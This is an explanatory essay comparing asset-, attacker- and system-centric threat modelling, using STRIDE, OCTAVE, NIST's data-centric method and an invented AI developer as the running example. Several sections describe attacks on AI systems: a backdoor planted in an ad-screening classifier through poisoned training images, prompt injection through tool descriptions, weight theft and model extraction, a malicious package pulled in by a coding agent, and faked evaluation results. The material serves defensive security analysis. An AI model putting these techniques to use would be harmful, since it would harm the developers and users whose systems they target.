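# Starting a Threat Model from Assets, Attackers or the System

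## What a threat model is and what its starting point decides

Threat modelling means working out how someone could attack a system and what its owners should do about it, ideally before anyone tries. The written result, a threat model, may cover a phone app, a bank's network or a whole industry. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* lists the usual contents: a description of the subject, the assumptions behind the analysis, the threats, an action for each threat, and a way of checking that the actions worked.

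Practitioners mostly agree about those contents but disagree about where to begin. Some start with the things worth protecting, some with the people who might attack, and some with a drawing of how the system works.

### The basic words

A burglary illustrates the basic terms. A threat is something that could go wrong through someone's deliberate act, such as a burglar taking the jewellery. The burglar is the attacker, and the jewellery is an asset, something of value that needs protection. An unlatched window is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The latch is a control, a measure that prevents an attack or limits the harm. An attack vector is a kind of route by which an attacker could reach an asset, such as forcing a window or talking their way past the house-sitter. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), a survey for the US Department of Homeland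 Security, counts physical attacks, social engineering (tricking people) and supply-chain attacks (tampering with a product before it arrives) as attack vectors alongside purely digital ones.

People use "threat" both for the attacker and for what might go wrong, as Adam Shostack points out in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008). Shostack ran threat modelling for Microsoft's secure-development programme and later wrote a standard textbook on it. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, covers accidents as well as attacks. A server might go offline because of a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, a careless one, a hardware fault or a power cut, and organisations have to plan for all five. But attackers, unlike accidents, change their timing, target, resources or method in response to the defences they meet, which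 NIST calls "threat shifting". That is a good reason to analyse deliberate acts separately.

The other troublesome word is "asset". NIST uses it for any resource that an organisation values, including its reputation. Shostack's *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* (2008) uses it more narrowly, for the digital things that an attacker wants to read, tamper with or deny to their owner. An administrator's password doesn't fit either meaning well, because people value it, and attackers want it, only for the access it gives. It is a stepping stone, and Shostack's *Helpful Tools* (2014), an appendix to the textbook, counts stepping stones as assets only "in the most limited sense". So people who are told to start from the assets can produce quite different lists.

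### Two activities with one name

Shostack's *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* distinguishes two activities that are both called threat modeling, and gives a question that goes with each. The first is requirements elicitation, which means stating what a system must withstand. When an engineer is asked "What's your threat model?", the answer is usually a phrase about attackers, such as someone with an ordinary user's account or a thief who has the laptop and unlimited time. The second is design analysis, the search for flaws in a particular design. The answer to "Have you threat modeled that component?", if there is one, is a list of those flaws. At Microsoft in 2008, the term almost always meant design analysis.

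The people who write the internet's technical standards have a well-known threat model of the requirements kind, which Shostack reprints. Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver, who wrote it, assume that the computers at the two ends of a conversation have not been compromised and that the attacker controls nearly everything in between. The attacker can read, remove or alter any packet of data, or forge one that seems to come from a trusted machine. Rescorla and Korver leave out compromised end computers because defending against them is extraordinarily difficult, though they note that a good protocol can limit the damage. A designer who accepts this model knows what a protocol must withstand, but not where a particular protocol is flawed. Finding the flaws takes design analysis, which means going through the messages one at a time to see where a forged packet does harm.

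Much of the argument over starting points comes from confusing these two jobs. The answer to the requirements question is a description of an attacker, so there is little choice but to start with attackers. To search a design for flaws, a team needs some description of the design. An engineer who insists that every threat model begins with the adversary and one who insists that it begins with a diagram may each be right about their own job. But even people who are clearly discussing design analysis disagree about where to start it.

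Most current methods for that kind of work share four questions, whose wording Shostack settled between 2006 and 2014. Teams usually answer the first, "What are we working on?", with a diagram. They answer "What can go wrong?" with a list of threats. For "What are we going to do about it?", they decide whether to reduce each threat, remove the feature that creates it, transfer the risk to someone else, or accept it. For "Did we do a good job?", they review the model and whether the exercise was worth their time. Shostack (2024) writes in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that the questions organise most modern work in the field. He has a stake in that claim, but OWASP, a software-security organisation, also finds in its *Threat Modeling Project* documentation that most techniques answer one or more of the four.

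A team can follow the four questions faithfully and still begin with what it wants to protect. The questions seem to favor starting from a diagram, because the first, "What are we working on?", is about the system and none of them mentions an asset or an attacker. However, Tufts includes listing assets under that first question, before drawing the architecture.

### Three places to begin

Shostack introduces the three starting points with the example of a home. People who think about its safety think about assets, such as their families, jewellery and irreplaceable photographs. They also think about attackers, especially burglars, and about the system, which here is the building with its walls, its picture window and the tree that is easy to climb when someone has forgotten the keys. Most households switch between these approaches without noticing.

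Each line of thought has a counterpart in software. An asset-centric team lists what the software holds, such as a database of customers' credit cards or a file of encrypted passwords, and considers how an attacker might get at each item. An attacker-centric team asks who might want those things and what they are capable of, then works out how they would attack. A system-centric team draws the system and considers what could go wrong with each part. Other writers call this approach software-, design- or architecture-centric. The software's equivalents of fences and windows are the places where it accepts files or listens for network connections. Together they make up its attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can first interact with it.

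Bodeau and her co-authors divide the field the same way. NIST's guide also describes three approaches, two of which start from threats or from assets and impacts, as Shostack's do, while the third starts from vulnerabilities. This differs slightly from starting from a diagram, because a team can list known weaknesses without knowing how the whole system fits together.

Whichever starting point a team chooses, it will probably end up describing assets, attackers and the system. By Tufts's standard, a well-written threat names the person who acts, the conditions that person needs, what they do, and the consequences for assets and users, so a single entry covers all three. Whole methods combine them too. Microsoft's older guide, *Threat Modeling*, starts with "Identify Assets" and moves to an overview of the architecture in step two. In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's more recent process,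 *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, teams pick out the critical components on a data-flow diagram (a drawing of processes, data stores, outside parties and the data that moves between them). They then brainstorm attacks on those components from ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. According to NIST, the approaches entail the same activities, "albeit in different order".

NIST says that the starting point can bias the results and cause a team to miss some risks, and it recommends a second pass from another starting point. Bodeau and colleagues explain that an analyst who starts with assets, attackers or the system uses unspoken assumptions about the other two to decide how far to look. For example, a homeowner who lists valuables has already imagined a burglar, so the list includes the jewellery but not the boiler.

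In *Strategies for Threat Modeling*, a chapter of his 2014 textbook, Shostack calls a focus on software "usually the most appropriate strategy". In 2020 he and fourteen other practitioners published the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a joint statement of principles that cautions against exaggerated attention to "adversaries, assets, or techniques". The list leaves out the system. The omission is understandable, since the signatories define threat modelling as the analysis of representations of a system, but that definition favours starting from the system before the approaches have been compared.

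### An invented AI developer

The consequences of the order are easier to see with an example, an imaginary frontier AI developer. Such a company trains AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. It has four kinds of assets: model weights, code, algorithmic insights and data. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The code trains and serves the model. Algorithmic insights are unpublished techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build.

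A data-flow diagram of this company, kept deliberately small, has seventeen elements.

| Kind of element | What the diagram shows | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside parties | data supplier; customers | 2 |
| Processes | data preparation; training; evaluation; inference | 4 |
| Stores | training data; code; weights | 3 |
| Flows | supplier to preparation; preparation to training data; training data to training; code to training; training to weights; weights to evaluation; weights to inference; customers to and from inference | 8 |

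The supplier sends raw data, which the company cleans and stores. Training combines that data with the code and produces weights. Evaluation tests what the resulting model can do, and inference runs it to answer customers' requests. The traffic between customers and inference goes both ways but counts as one flow.

Forty of the company's researchers know an unpublished training recipe that isn't shown on the diagram. The recipe is an algorithmic insight that competitors would pay a great deal for.

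### What the order settles

The starting point most obviously affects what the team writes down in its first hour. If the team starts from assets, it lists the weights, the code, the training data and the recipe. If it starts from the system, it lists the seventeen elements, which don't include the recipe. If it starts from attackers, it lists possible attackers and their aims, such as those of a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang, a rival company or a resentful employee.

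What the team overlooks depends on what it listed. Suppose an attacker alters the evaluation results so that a dangerous model appears safe. A team working from the asset list could easily miss this because nothing on the list has been stolen, whereas a team working from the diagram routinely examines the evaluation step. Or suppose a rival hires three of the forty researchers. No data crosses any line on the diagram, so the system-centric team may never discuss it. The attacker-centric team probably would, since rivals and spies recruit people, but it may miss training data doctored by the data supplier if it hasn't considered the supplier a possible attacker. A careful team could catch any of these threats from any starting point, but some are much easier to miss from one than from another.

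The order also determines who has to take part. Shostack, in *Starting the Threat Modeling Project*, a passage he cut from the 2014 textbook, would begin with a diagram of the whole system and invite people who know the software and its data flows, plus someone who knows threat modelling if possible. At the AI developer, the people who know the software are engineers. An asset-centric session needs people, often executives, who can say what the company would suffer from each loss. The security consultant Gunnar Peterson considers this an advantage. He argues that in a bank or a healthcare company, talking about accounts and confidential data engages more of the organisation and makes it easier to tie a threat to a business impact. Shostack, in *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, replies that the extra people make the exercise more expensive, and that those who build software should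 start from the software because they know it best. His answer to the title's question, "it depends who you are", concedes a fair amount to Peterson, since a consultant talking to senior managers who have no idea how their systems connect may well have to start from the money. An attacker-centric session needs people who know what particular attackers want and can do, and few engineers have that knowledge.

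A diagram also helps a team decide when to stop, because its elements can be counted. Shostack offers two tests: everyone agrees that the diagram represents the system, and the team has filed the problems it found as bugs. As a rough check on the number of bugs, he expects a team that uses STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, to find about five threats per element, or about 85 for the AI developer. An earlier version of his rule allowed six threats for each process, three for each flow, three and a half for each store and two for each outside party, which comes to 62.5. Shostack dropped it because it took more work to reach approximately the same answer, though on this diagram the two answers differ by more than 20. Either figure is more useful as a sign that a team with ten threats has stopped early than as a target.

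Even a full count shows only that the team has looked everywhere on its own diagram. Shostack compares this stage to having checked that every door and window has a lock, which may be enough, or may not be if the law, the stakes or the customers require more. An asset-centric team has a shorter list but a less clear stopping point. It can tick off the weights as an item, but it has no similar count of the ways someone might reach them. An attacker-centric team can stop once it believes that the attackers it named would fail, but it has to revisit that judgement whenever those attackers acquire new skills.

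## Starting from assets

The main argument for starting from assets is that people care about security because they have things to lose. A team that first agrees on the losses it fears can concentrate on the parts of the system where those losses could happen. It can also explain the work to the managers who pay for it, which was Peterson's point about banks and healthcare companies. Shostack, who would have most engineers start elsewhere, agrees that assets help tie threats to business impact. In his experience, though, assets come up after someone has found a flaw, when people are discussing how much it matters.

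McCamant's *Day 8*, the slides for a University of Minnesota lecture on secure software, describes two uses of assets in threat modelling. Knowing what attackers want helps a team predict what they will do, and knowing which losses would hurt most helps it decide what to defend first. These uses call for different lists of assets, because attackers and defenders don't always value the same things.

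### Three senses of "asset"

Shostack's *Assets, Again* uses the word "asset" for things you want to protect, things attackers want, and stepping stones to either. These categories overlap, since a bank and a bank robber both value the money. But a company values its reputation, which a thief can't take and use. The owner of a cheap webcam hardly notices its spare bandwidth, while someone assembling thousands of hijacked devices to flood a website wants it. An administrator's password is only a stepping stone to other assets.

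Shostack gives a less obvious case in *The Asset Trap*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had got into US government networks through software from SolarWinds. An Associated Press article raised the possibility that they had taken nuclear secrets, COVID-19 vaccine data or blueprints for new weapons. Americans value all of these, but Russia already has nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see what harm it could do with vaccine data. Shostack guessed that the most valuable target was DKIM keys, which few agencies would have put on a list of things they value. Mail servers use these keys to sign outgoing messages so that recipients can check where they came from. An attacker with the keys could forge an email from an official, about rigging an election for instance, and it would pass every check.

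The keys could be something the attackers wanted or a stepping stone to spreading lies, and Shostack doesn't think it matters which. The weapons blueprints probably belong on both sides' lists, since Russia could copy the weapons or look for their weaknesses. He admits he doesn't know whether his guess or the reporter's is right. Still, the example shows that a team that lists assets only in the defender's sense may guard the vaccine data and forget the keys. A team that starts from assets should therefore go through all three senses and write down which one applies to each item.

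Starting from assets can produce a very long list. The examples in the appendix to Shostack's textbook include janitorial staff, hiring, the stock price and employee morale. He includes intangible assets reluctantly, because of the "chasm" between them and any threat a team could address. The more workable asset-centric methods start by narrowing the list.

### NIST's four steps for data

A threat model that starts from assets can be narrowed to consider only data. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft publication for NIST, set out a method for protecting selected data within a particular system. They argue that general best practice isn't enough because it addresses common attacks on typical systems. An organisation can follow all of it without knowing whether its most valuable data is safe where it is held.

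Suppose a company wants to protect a spreadsheet of salaries on a manager's laptop. The method has four steps:

1. **Identify the system and the data of interest.** The team records where the spreadsheet may legitimately be: on the disk, in transit over a network, in memory while someone is editing it, at the keyboard, and on the screen or a printed page. It also records who may use the data and whether confidentiality, integrity or availability matters most. For salaries, confidentiality probably comes first.
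2. **Identify and select attack vectors.** For each location, the team considers how an attacker could reach the data. Someone could steal the laptop, send the manager a malicious attachment, intercept the file on its way to the accounts department, or pick up a printout. The team rarely has time to study every vector, so it keeps those that seem likeliest or most harmful.
3. **Describe the controls.** For each remaining vector, the team lists the measures that would help, how well they would work, and what they would cost in money or convenience. Disk encryption protects the file on a stolen laptop that is switched off, but not from a malicious attachment that the manager opens while working.
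4. **Analyse the model.** The team compares the controls across all the vectors and decides which to adopt. A moderately good control that helps against three vectors may be a better choice than an excellent one that helps against a single vector.

The first step already requires some description of the system, since the team can't say where the data goes without knowing how the system works. But the team only has to describe the parts that the data passes through, which may be four or five programs on a laptop with a hundred.

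The guide has been a draft for more than ten years. Public comments closed in April 2016, and in January 2025 NIST added a note that it "plans to finalize this publication". NIST's page for the guide lists no version after the 2016 draft.

### OCTAVE, for whole organisations

OCTAVE (Operationally Critical Threat, Asset, and Vulnerability Evaluation) applies the same idea beyond a single system. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University published the framework in 1999 and developed the method to help the US Department of Defense comply with a law on the privacy of health records.

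*Introducing OCTAVE Allegro* (Caralli, Stevens and colleagues, 2007) describes three versions of the OCTAVE method. The original is for organisations with 300 or more employees. In a series of workshops, a team drawn from management, operations and the IT department chooses the organisation's most critical information assets and identifies threats to them. The team then examines the computing infrastructure for weaknesses and draws up a plan. OCTAVE-S, a version for organisations of about 100 people or fewer, relies on three to five people who already know the organisation well instead of holding workshops.

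The 2007 version, OCTAVE Allegro, has eight steps. The organisation first decides how it will measure harm, and then writes a profile of each critical information asset, including its security requirements. Next it lists each asset's "containers", every place where the asset is stored, transported or processed. The team works through those containers to find areas of concern, which it develops into threat scenarios. In the last three steps it identifies the resulting risks, analyses them and chooses a response.

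Containers can be technical, physical or human. Forty researchers at the example AI developer know the training recipe, so an Allegro team would list them as containers and would have to consider what happens if a rival hires one.

OCTAVE is weaker on technical detail. *Threat Modeling: A Summary of Available Methods* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), a survey from the same institute, says that OCTAVE assesses organisational risks but doesn't address technological ones. The survey also describes the method as time-consuming and its documentation as large and vague. A hospital could learn from OCTAVE that its patient records are most exposed in the appointment system, but an engineer would still have to find the flaw that exposes them.

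### A first attempt to automate the search

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool meant to automate some of that search for AI systems. Users name a key asset and the property they want to preserve, such as the confidentiality of customer data. They then draw the system with a library of 72 symbols for AI components. The tool identifies the other assets from the drawing, looks them up in public catalogues of AI threats, and highlights the threats to the key asset. The user decides which threats are relevant, picks controls, and can estimate the remaining financial risk.

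The developers tried it at a law firm that was considering using a language model to draft letters. The tool found ten assets in the drawing, and focusing on confidentiality reduced them to four. For the customer information, it suggested six threats, three of which were relevant to a company that wouldn't be training a model itself. This illustrates how naming an asset early can shorten the work.

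The other test of the tool is harder to interpret. Four experts had found 44 threats to a healthcare data platform, and seven people without security expertise then modelled the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, found every relevant threat. But the tool's catalogue of 96 threats already included everything the experts had found, so the participants only had to recognise the right entries. Nobody attempted the task without the tool, so we can't tell how much it helped.

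### Assets and what an attacker can do to them

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, who work at Intel, have a more ambitious method in *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025). They describe every attack as a set of assets together with what the attacker must be able to do to each one.

They illustrate this with the theft of encrypted personal records. The records are valuable in themselves, while the encryption key is valuable only because it protects them. To learn what is in the records, an attacker must be able to read both. Even without direct access to the key, a patient attacker may be able to reconstruct it from small variations in how the encryption software behaves, such as how long it takes to run. So the list includes the key, as a stepping stone, along with the records. It also states exactly what an attacker must be able to do to the key.

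Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that AI systems need their own list of assets because developers don't write a model's decision rules directly. A training process derives the rules from data, so an attacker can change what a model does without touching the model. Their list has eight types of assets.

| Asset type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inputs | users' prompts, earlier conversation, retrieved documents, descriptions of tools the model can use |
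| Outputs | generated text, error messages, actions that the model requests |
| Output details | confidence scores, explanations of a decision |
| Datasets | training data, validation data, documents for retrieval |
| Model parameters | weights, intermediate values while the model runs, updates during training |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | performance thresholds, rules about data quality |
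| Validation or monitoring results | accuracy reports, records of where the model fails |
| Hyperparameters | model architecture, learning rates, settings for selecting data |

An ordinary asset list could easily omit some of these. A record of where a model fails has little resale value, but it is very useful to anyone planning the next attack. Confidence scores have their own row because some attacks need them, not just the model's answer.

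Security analysts usually classify harm to an asset as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. These categories are too coarse here. An attacker who slips a few doctored images into a training set and one who can rewrite the entire set both damage its integrity, but they can do very different things. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore divide confidentiality into four capabilities and integrity into four more, and keep availability as one, for a total of nine.

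| Capability | What the attacker can do with the asset | Weaker capabilities it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Make arbitrary changes | alter any part of it | all the others except monitor (withhold by deleting it) |
| Make limited changes | alter some of it, or alter it within constraints | contribute, influence, partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Influence | affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset | indirectly inspect |
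| Contribute | add to it without being able to read it | influence and indirectly inspect, but only for the attacker's own additions |
| Inspect | read all of it | partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Partially inspect | read some of it | indirectly inspect |
| Indirectly inspect | infer its properties from its use or effects | none |
| Monitor | see whether and how often the system uses it | none |
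| Withhold | prevent others from using it | none |

The right-hand column saves work. If a flaw lets an attacker rewrite the training data, the analyst records only that capability, and the weaker ones follow automatically. The table is deliberately conservative. For example, an attacker who can overwrite a file can't always read it, but the table lists reading as implied. The team can strike out an implied capability that doesn't apply, which is safer than having to remember to add one that does.

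### How capabilities carry over

Attackers often control only part of an asset. Under Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' rule, a capability over part of an asset gives a capability over the whole, though usually a weaker one. In their example, a dataset combines two sources, one of which belongs to an attacker. People inspect the data while labelling it, so the attacker can make only limited changes to that source without getting caught. The attacker can't see the other source. The attacker can therefore contribute to the dataset as a whole but has no stronger capability over it.

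Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, works in a similar way. Many AI systems insert descriptions of the available tools into each prompt. An attacker who can write anything in one of those descriptions can add text to the prompt without seeing what the user typed.

Deciding how much weaker the capability becomes takes some judgement, and two careful teams could easily decide differently. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that arbitrary changes to some of the raw data amount to limited changes to the dataset, whereas arbitrary changes to a tool description amount only to contributing to the prompt. In both cases, the attacker has complete control over one part of the asset. The choice matters because limited changes, unlike contributing, imply some ability to read the asset.

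Capabilities also carry over between assets when one depends on the other. An attacker who can make arbitrary changes to the training data can influence the resulting model, and one who can falsify validation results can influence the hyperparameters that developers choose in response. Read access can carry over in the opposite direction, from a model to its training data. A model memorises some of that data, so someone who studies the model's behaviour can indirectly inspect the data. When one model's output becomes another's input, as when AI agents work together, control over the first gives some control over the second.

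### Matching capabilities to attacks

The method has two phases. In the first, the team maps what attackers could do to the assets in its system. It divides the system into stages, typically data collection, training and deployment, and lists the asset types present at each. For every asset, it records which capability each vulnerability it knows about would give an attacker.

The stage matters because the same asset is exposed in different ways at different times. The software that collects a dataset needs to change it, but the training software only needs to read it, so a developer can give the training software read-only access. The deployed system usually doesn't contain the dataset, except for whatever the model has memorised.

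Most companies also use components they didn't make, such as a pretrained model, and they can't search the supplier's system for vulnerabilities. For each one, the team writes down what it assumes an attacker might have been able to do before the component arrived, and why. The worst case, in which an attacker had complete control, is always possible but not very informative. A team might assume the attacker could do less if there are reliable records of how the supplier made the component, if the supplier has a good reputation, or if many people have used and studied the component. A pretrained model from a large AI company would probably get a milder assumption than one from an anonymous account. The team records these assumptions as capabilities too, so they go on the same map.

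The second phase uses a catalogue that lists, for each attack, the assets involved and the minimum capability the attacker needs over each. A program can then compare the catalogue with the map. Let *F* be all the pairs of asset and capability on the map, including the implied ones, and let *R* be the pairs an attack requires. The attack is in scope if every pair in *R* is also in *F* (*R* ⊆ *F*). For an attack that is in scope, the output includes the vulnerabilities or assumptions that make it possible. For one that isn't, the output includes the requirement that attackers can't meet, so the team knows when to reconsider. The team chooses mitigations last.

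This lets specialists cooperate without learning each other's fields. A hardware engineer may know that a voltage glitch could briefly alter a model's weights while it runs, but not what an attacker would gain from it. The engineer only needs to record the capability, because the catalogue gives the consequence, such as harmful content getting past a filter.

However, the published algorithm checks only whether some attacker could meet each requirement, not whether the same attacker could meet them all. If an employee can alter the training data and an unrelated stranger can alter the inputs, the program will report an attack that needs both. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do tell teams to consider attackers with different levels of access separately, but their published matching procedure has no step for this. The error is on the cautious side, and the reported attack could be possible if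 the two people worked together.

### The backdoor example

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues work through an attack on an image classifier that screens adverts. The attacker wants to run racist or extremist adverts that the classifier would normally block. To create a backdoor, the attacker arranges for some of the training images labelled "benign" to contain a trigger, such as a faint pattern of visual noise. The classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless adverts. When the attacker adds the same pattern to a prohibited advert, the classifier lets it through.

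The attacker needs access to both the training data and the inputs. They have to doctor the training data to create the backdoor and submit an advert to use it, which they can't do if, for example, they can't afford the space.

To find the minimum capability over the training data, the researchers compare four ways of tampering with it:

- The attacker publishes a dataset that already contains the trigger and waits for the company to use it. The changes have to be subtle enough to escape notice, so this counts as making limited changes.
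- The attacker breaks into the company's systems and alters the data during collection or in storage. This is also making limited changes, for the same reason.
- The attacker compromises the software that varies the images just before training. Nobody saves or reviews those temporary versions, so the attacker can make arbitrary changes.
- The attacker creates new, innocent-looking images with the trigger and gets the company to collect them. This requires only the ability to contribute.

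The last of these requires the least of the attacker, who doesn't have to break into anything or see anyone else's data. The catalogue entry for a backdoor therefore lists "contribute" for the training data. It lists "make limited changes" for the inputs because the attacker has to add the trigger without changing the rest of the advert.

Suppose a team has found a flaw in its image-varying software and recorded that an attacker could make arbitrary changes to the training data. An attacker who can do that can also contribute data, which meets the attack's first requirement. The second is met because anyone who buys an advert controls what it looks like. The backdoor is therefore in scope, even if the person who reported the flaw has never heard of backdoors.

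The team doesn't have to fix that flaw. Retraining a model is expensive, and a company might prefer to have a second model check the first one's decisions. This check could also protect the company from backdoors that arrive by a route it hasn't discovered.

### Why it might scale better

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues contrast their method with working attack by attack. In that approach, a team takes an attack from a catalogue such as ATLAS, MITRE's collection of techniques against AI systems, and checks whether each step would succeed against the product. To do this, the team needs to understand every part of the system that the attack touches, including parts that belong to suppliers. It has to go through the product again whenever a new attack appears.

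With the asset-centric method, the team studies each product once and someone breaks down each attack once. A company with ten products and fifty attacks would need 500 analyses if it worked attack by attack. The asset-centric method would need ten maps and fifty breakdowns, and software could make the 500 comparisons. A fifty-first attack would take one more breakdown instead of ten more analyses. Other companies could use the same catalogue of breakdowns, and two products built on the same pretrained model could share the assumptions about it, as long as someone keeps them up to date.

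That arithmetic slightly overstates the method's advantage, because a map takes much more work than a single analysis. Eight asset types at three stages make up to 24 combinations, and each could involve any of nine capabilities. Reuse also spreads mistakes. If the team overlooks a capability when it makes the map, the program will wrongly rule out every attack that depends on that capability. Someone analyzing each attack separately would look at the product afresh each time and might notice the omission.

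No measurement settles the matter. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have written software for the matching step, but they don't report how many threats it found, how long the work took, or how the results compare with another method's. They were still building the catalogue when they published.

Their longer examples also depart from their own scheme. One concerns an AI agent that writes and runs programs in Rust. An attacker publishes a malicious software package with the same name as one of the company's internal packages. The agent adds the package to a project without specifying where to get it, and the build tool downloads the attacker's version. The analysis is sensible and follows the attack across several assets, but these include login credentials and the environment in which the agent runs commands, neither of which is among the eight types. The capabilities are plain "read" and "write"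 access, so a program that relied on the standard vocabulary couldn't have matched them to the assets.

The method's first phase depends on vulnerabilities the team has found through "existing security analysis", and on a division of the system into stages. So the method adds an asset-centric layer to work that may have begun with a diagram. It doesn't generate threats from a bare list of assets, which Shostack says can't be done. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they recommend combining it with attack-by-attack analysis where feasible.

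### Starting from the weights

The example AI developer's weights are an asset in every sense. The company wants to protect them, and a rival would want them in order to run the model. They are also a stepping stone, since an attacker with a private copy could look for ways to defeat the safeguards on the public version. A team that starts with the weights would first look for the places where they exist or someone could affect them.

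| Position | Capability over the weights |
|---|---|
| An intruder who controls training | make arbitrary changes |
| An administrator who can copy files from the weights store | inspect |
| An intruder on the evaluation or inference machines | inspect |
| A customer who sends queries and reads the answers | indirectly inspect |
| The data supplier, who contributes to the training data | influence |

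Stealing the weights outright requires the ability to inspect them, so it is possible from the first three positions. Encrypting the weights store would help against the administrator, unless that person also has the key. It would do little to protect the weights on the inference machines, which normally have to decrypt them to run the model. Customers can't copy the weights, but they choose the inputs and see the outputs, which can be enough to build an approximation of the model.

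A backdoor is also possible. The supplier can contribute to the training data, and any customer can put a trigger in a query. The diagram shows them as separate parties, but nothing prevents a dishonest supplier from opening a customer account.

The eight asset types also help the team notice that someone could alter its evaluation results, a threat its original list made easy to miss. Validation results are a type of asset, so the team has to ask who could change them. The training recipe would count as a hyperparameter. But the stages of an AI system have no obvious place for what forty researchers remember, and OCTAVE's human containers are more useful for that.

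A team that starts from the weights still eventually has to examine the whole system. The weights store, the three processes that use it and the flows between them account for seven of the diagram's seventeen elements. Everything that feeds into training adds eight more, and the customers and their traffic add the last two. On a diagram this small, the benefit is that the team examines the inference machines, from which someone could steal the whole model, before the supplier's data feed.

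## Starting from the system

A team that starts from the system first examines all seventeen elements of the AI developer's diagram and later decides which matter most. The best-known version comes from Microsoft, which wanted a method that ordinary engineers could use without a security expert. Shostack describes it as four steps: draw the system, list the threats to each part, choose mitigations, and check the result.

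### Drawing the diagram

A data-flow diagram shows outside parties, which are people or systems the team doesn't control; processes, which are running code; stores, which hold data at rest; and flows, which carry data between the others. Microsoft chose these diagrams because engineers find them easy to understand and because many attacks on software involve the movement of data. According to Shostack, a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements.

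It is easy to leave something out of a diagram, so Microsoft gave developers some rules of thumb in a 2006 magazine article. Data has to come from somewhere, and if it goes into a database that nobody reads, the diagram is probably missing a reader. There must also be a process between a person and a disk. *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr, 2006) lists similar rules that a program can check. For example, every process needs at least one flow in and one flow out, and each flow can go in only one direction, because the data going each way is often different.

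The AI developer's diagram breaks these rules in three places. The evaluation process receives the weights but has no outgoing flow. The code store feeds training, but the diagram doesn't show anyone writing the code. The traffic between customers and inference should be two flows. The third correction is a technicality, but the other two matter. To fix the evaluation process, the team would have to draw where the results go and who reads them, and someone could alter the results along that path to make a dangerous model look safe. To fix the code store, the team would have to add the company's engineers to the diagram. A real team would make these corrections before going on, but the simplified version is enough to show how the method works.

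### Marking trust boundaries

Next the team draws dotted lines to mark trust boundaries, which separate areas with different privileges. Microsoft's current guidance for engineers, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, gives examples such as the boundary between the public internet and a private network, or between two virtual machines on the same computer. Callers often have to prove who they are before crossing a boundary, and the receiving side may need to check the data they send.

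Microsoft's 2006 article describes trust boundaries as perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram, since people trust their dentists with their teeth but not with their cars. At the AI developer, one obvious boundary separates the data supplier from data preparation, and another separates the customers from inference. A third should probably separate the weights store from inference, because few people need access to the store, while the inference machines process text from strangers all day. Another team might treat everything inside the company as a single trusted zone, and would then examine the traffic between the store and the inference machines much less closely.

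Shostack advises teams with no other preference to start with whatever crosses a boundary, because threats tend to cluster there.

### Applying STRIDE to each element

Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, pairs each of the six kinds of threat with the security property it violates.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Property violated | Example at the AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | impersonates someone or something | authentication | a stranger's machine poses as an inference server |
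| Tampering | modifies data or code | integrity | an intruder alters the training data |
| Repudiation | denies having done something | non-repudiation | an administrator denies having copied the weights |
| Information disclosure | exposes information to people who shouldn't see it | confidentiality | an intruder reads the weights |
| Denial of service | stops or slows a service | availability | a flood of requests keeps customers from using the model |
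| Elevation of privilege | gains abilities without permission | authorization | a customer gets the inference server to run commands |

The team doesn't have to consider all six STRIDE threats for every element. Larry Osterman, a veteran Microsoft developer, explains why in the 2007 Microsoft blog post *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling*. An attacker can impersonate a person, and a person can deny having done something, but it makes little sense to speak of elevating a person's privileges. A data store only holds data, so it has no privileges to elevate. Processes are subject to all six threats.

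| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E | Prompts each | Number on the diagram | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside parties | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Processes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Flows | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Stores | | ✓ | logs only | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 | 3 | 9 |

That gives the AI developer 4 + 24 + 24 + 9 = 61 prompts. Each prompt is only a reason to look for threats, and may lead to several or to none that anybody cares about.

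Logs are a special case because a company relies on them to show who did what. An attacker who wants to deny an action may erase the log or flood it with junk entries. None of the three stores on the diagram is a log. Shostack's discarded rule gave 62.5 threats instead of 61 because it added half a threat per store, presumably to allow for logs.

### One flow across a boundary

The flow from the weights store to inference carries a complete copy of the company's model, and the chart lists three prompts for it, including tampering and denial of service. For tampering, the team asks whether someone could alter the weights in transit, so that customers unknowingly use a different model. Denial of service is less worrying, because machines that already have a copy can keep working if someone blocks the transfer.

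Information disclosure takes longer to analyze. An eavesdropper on the network could copy the weights, and the standard defense is to encrypt the transfer. But encryption would not stop a machine posing as an inference server from requesting and receiving the weights, so the store must also verify which machine is asking. The team will meet this problem again when it considers spoofing against the inference process. Microsoft's 2006 article describes a little redundancy as useful because it gives the team a second chance to notice a threat.

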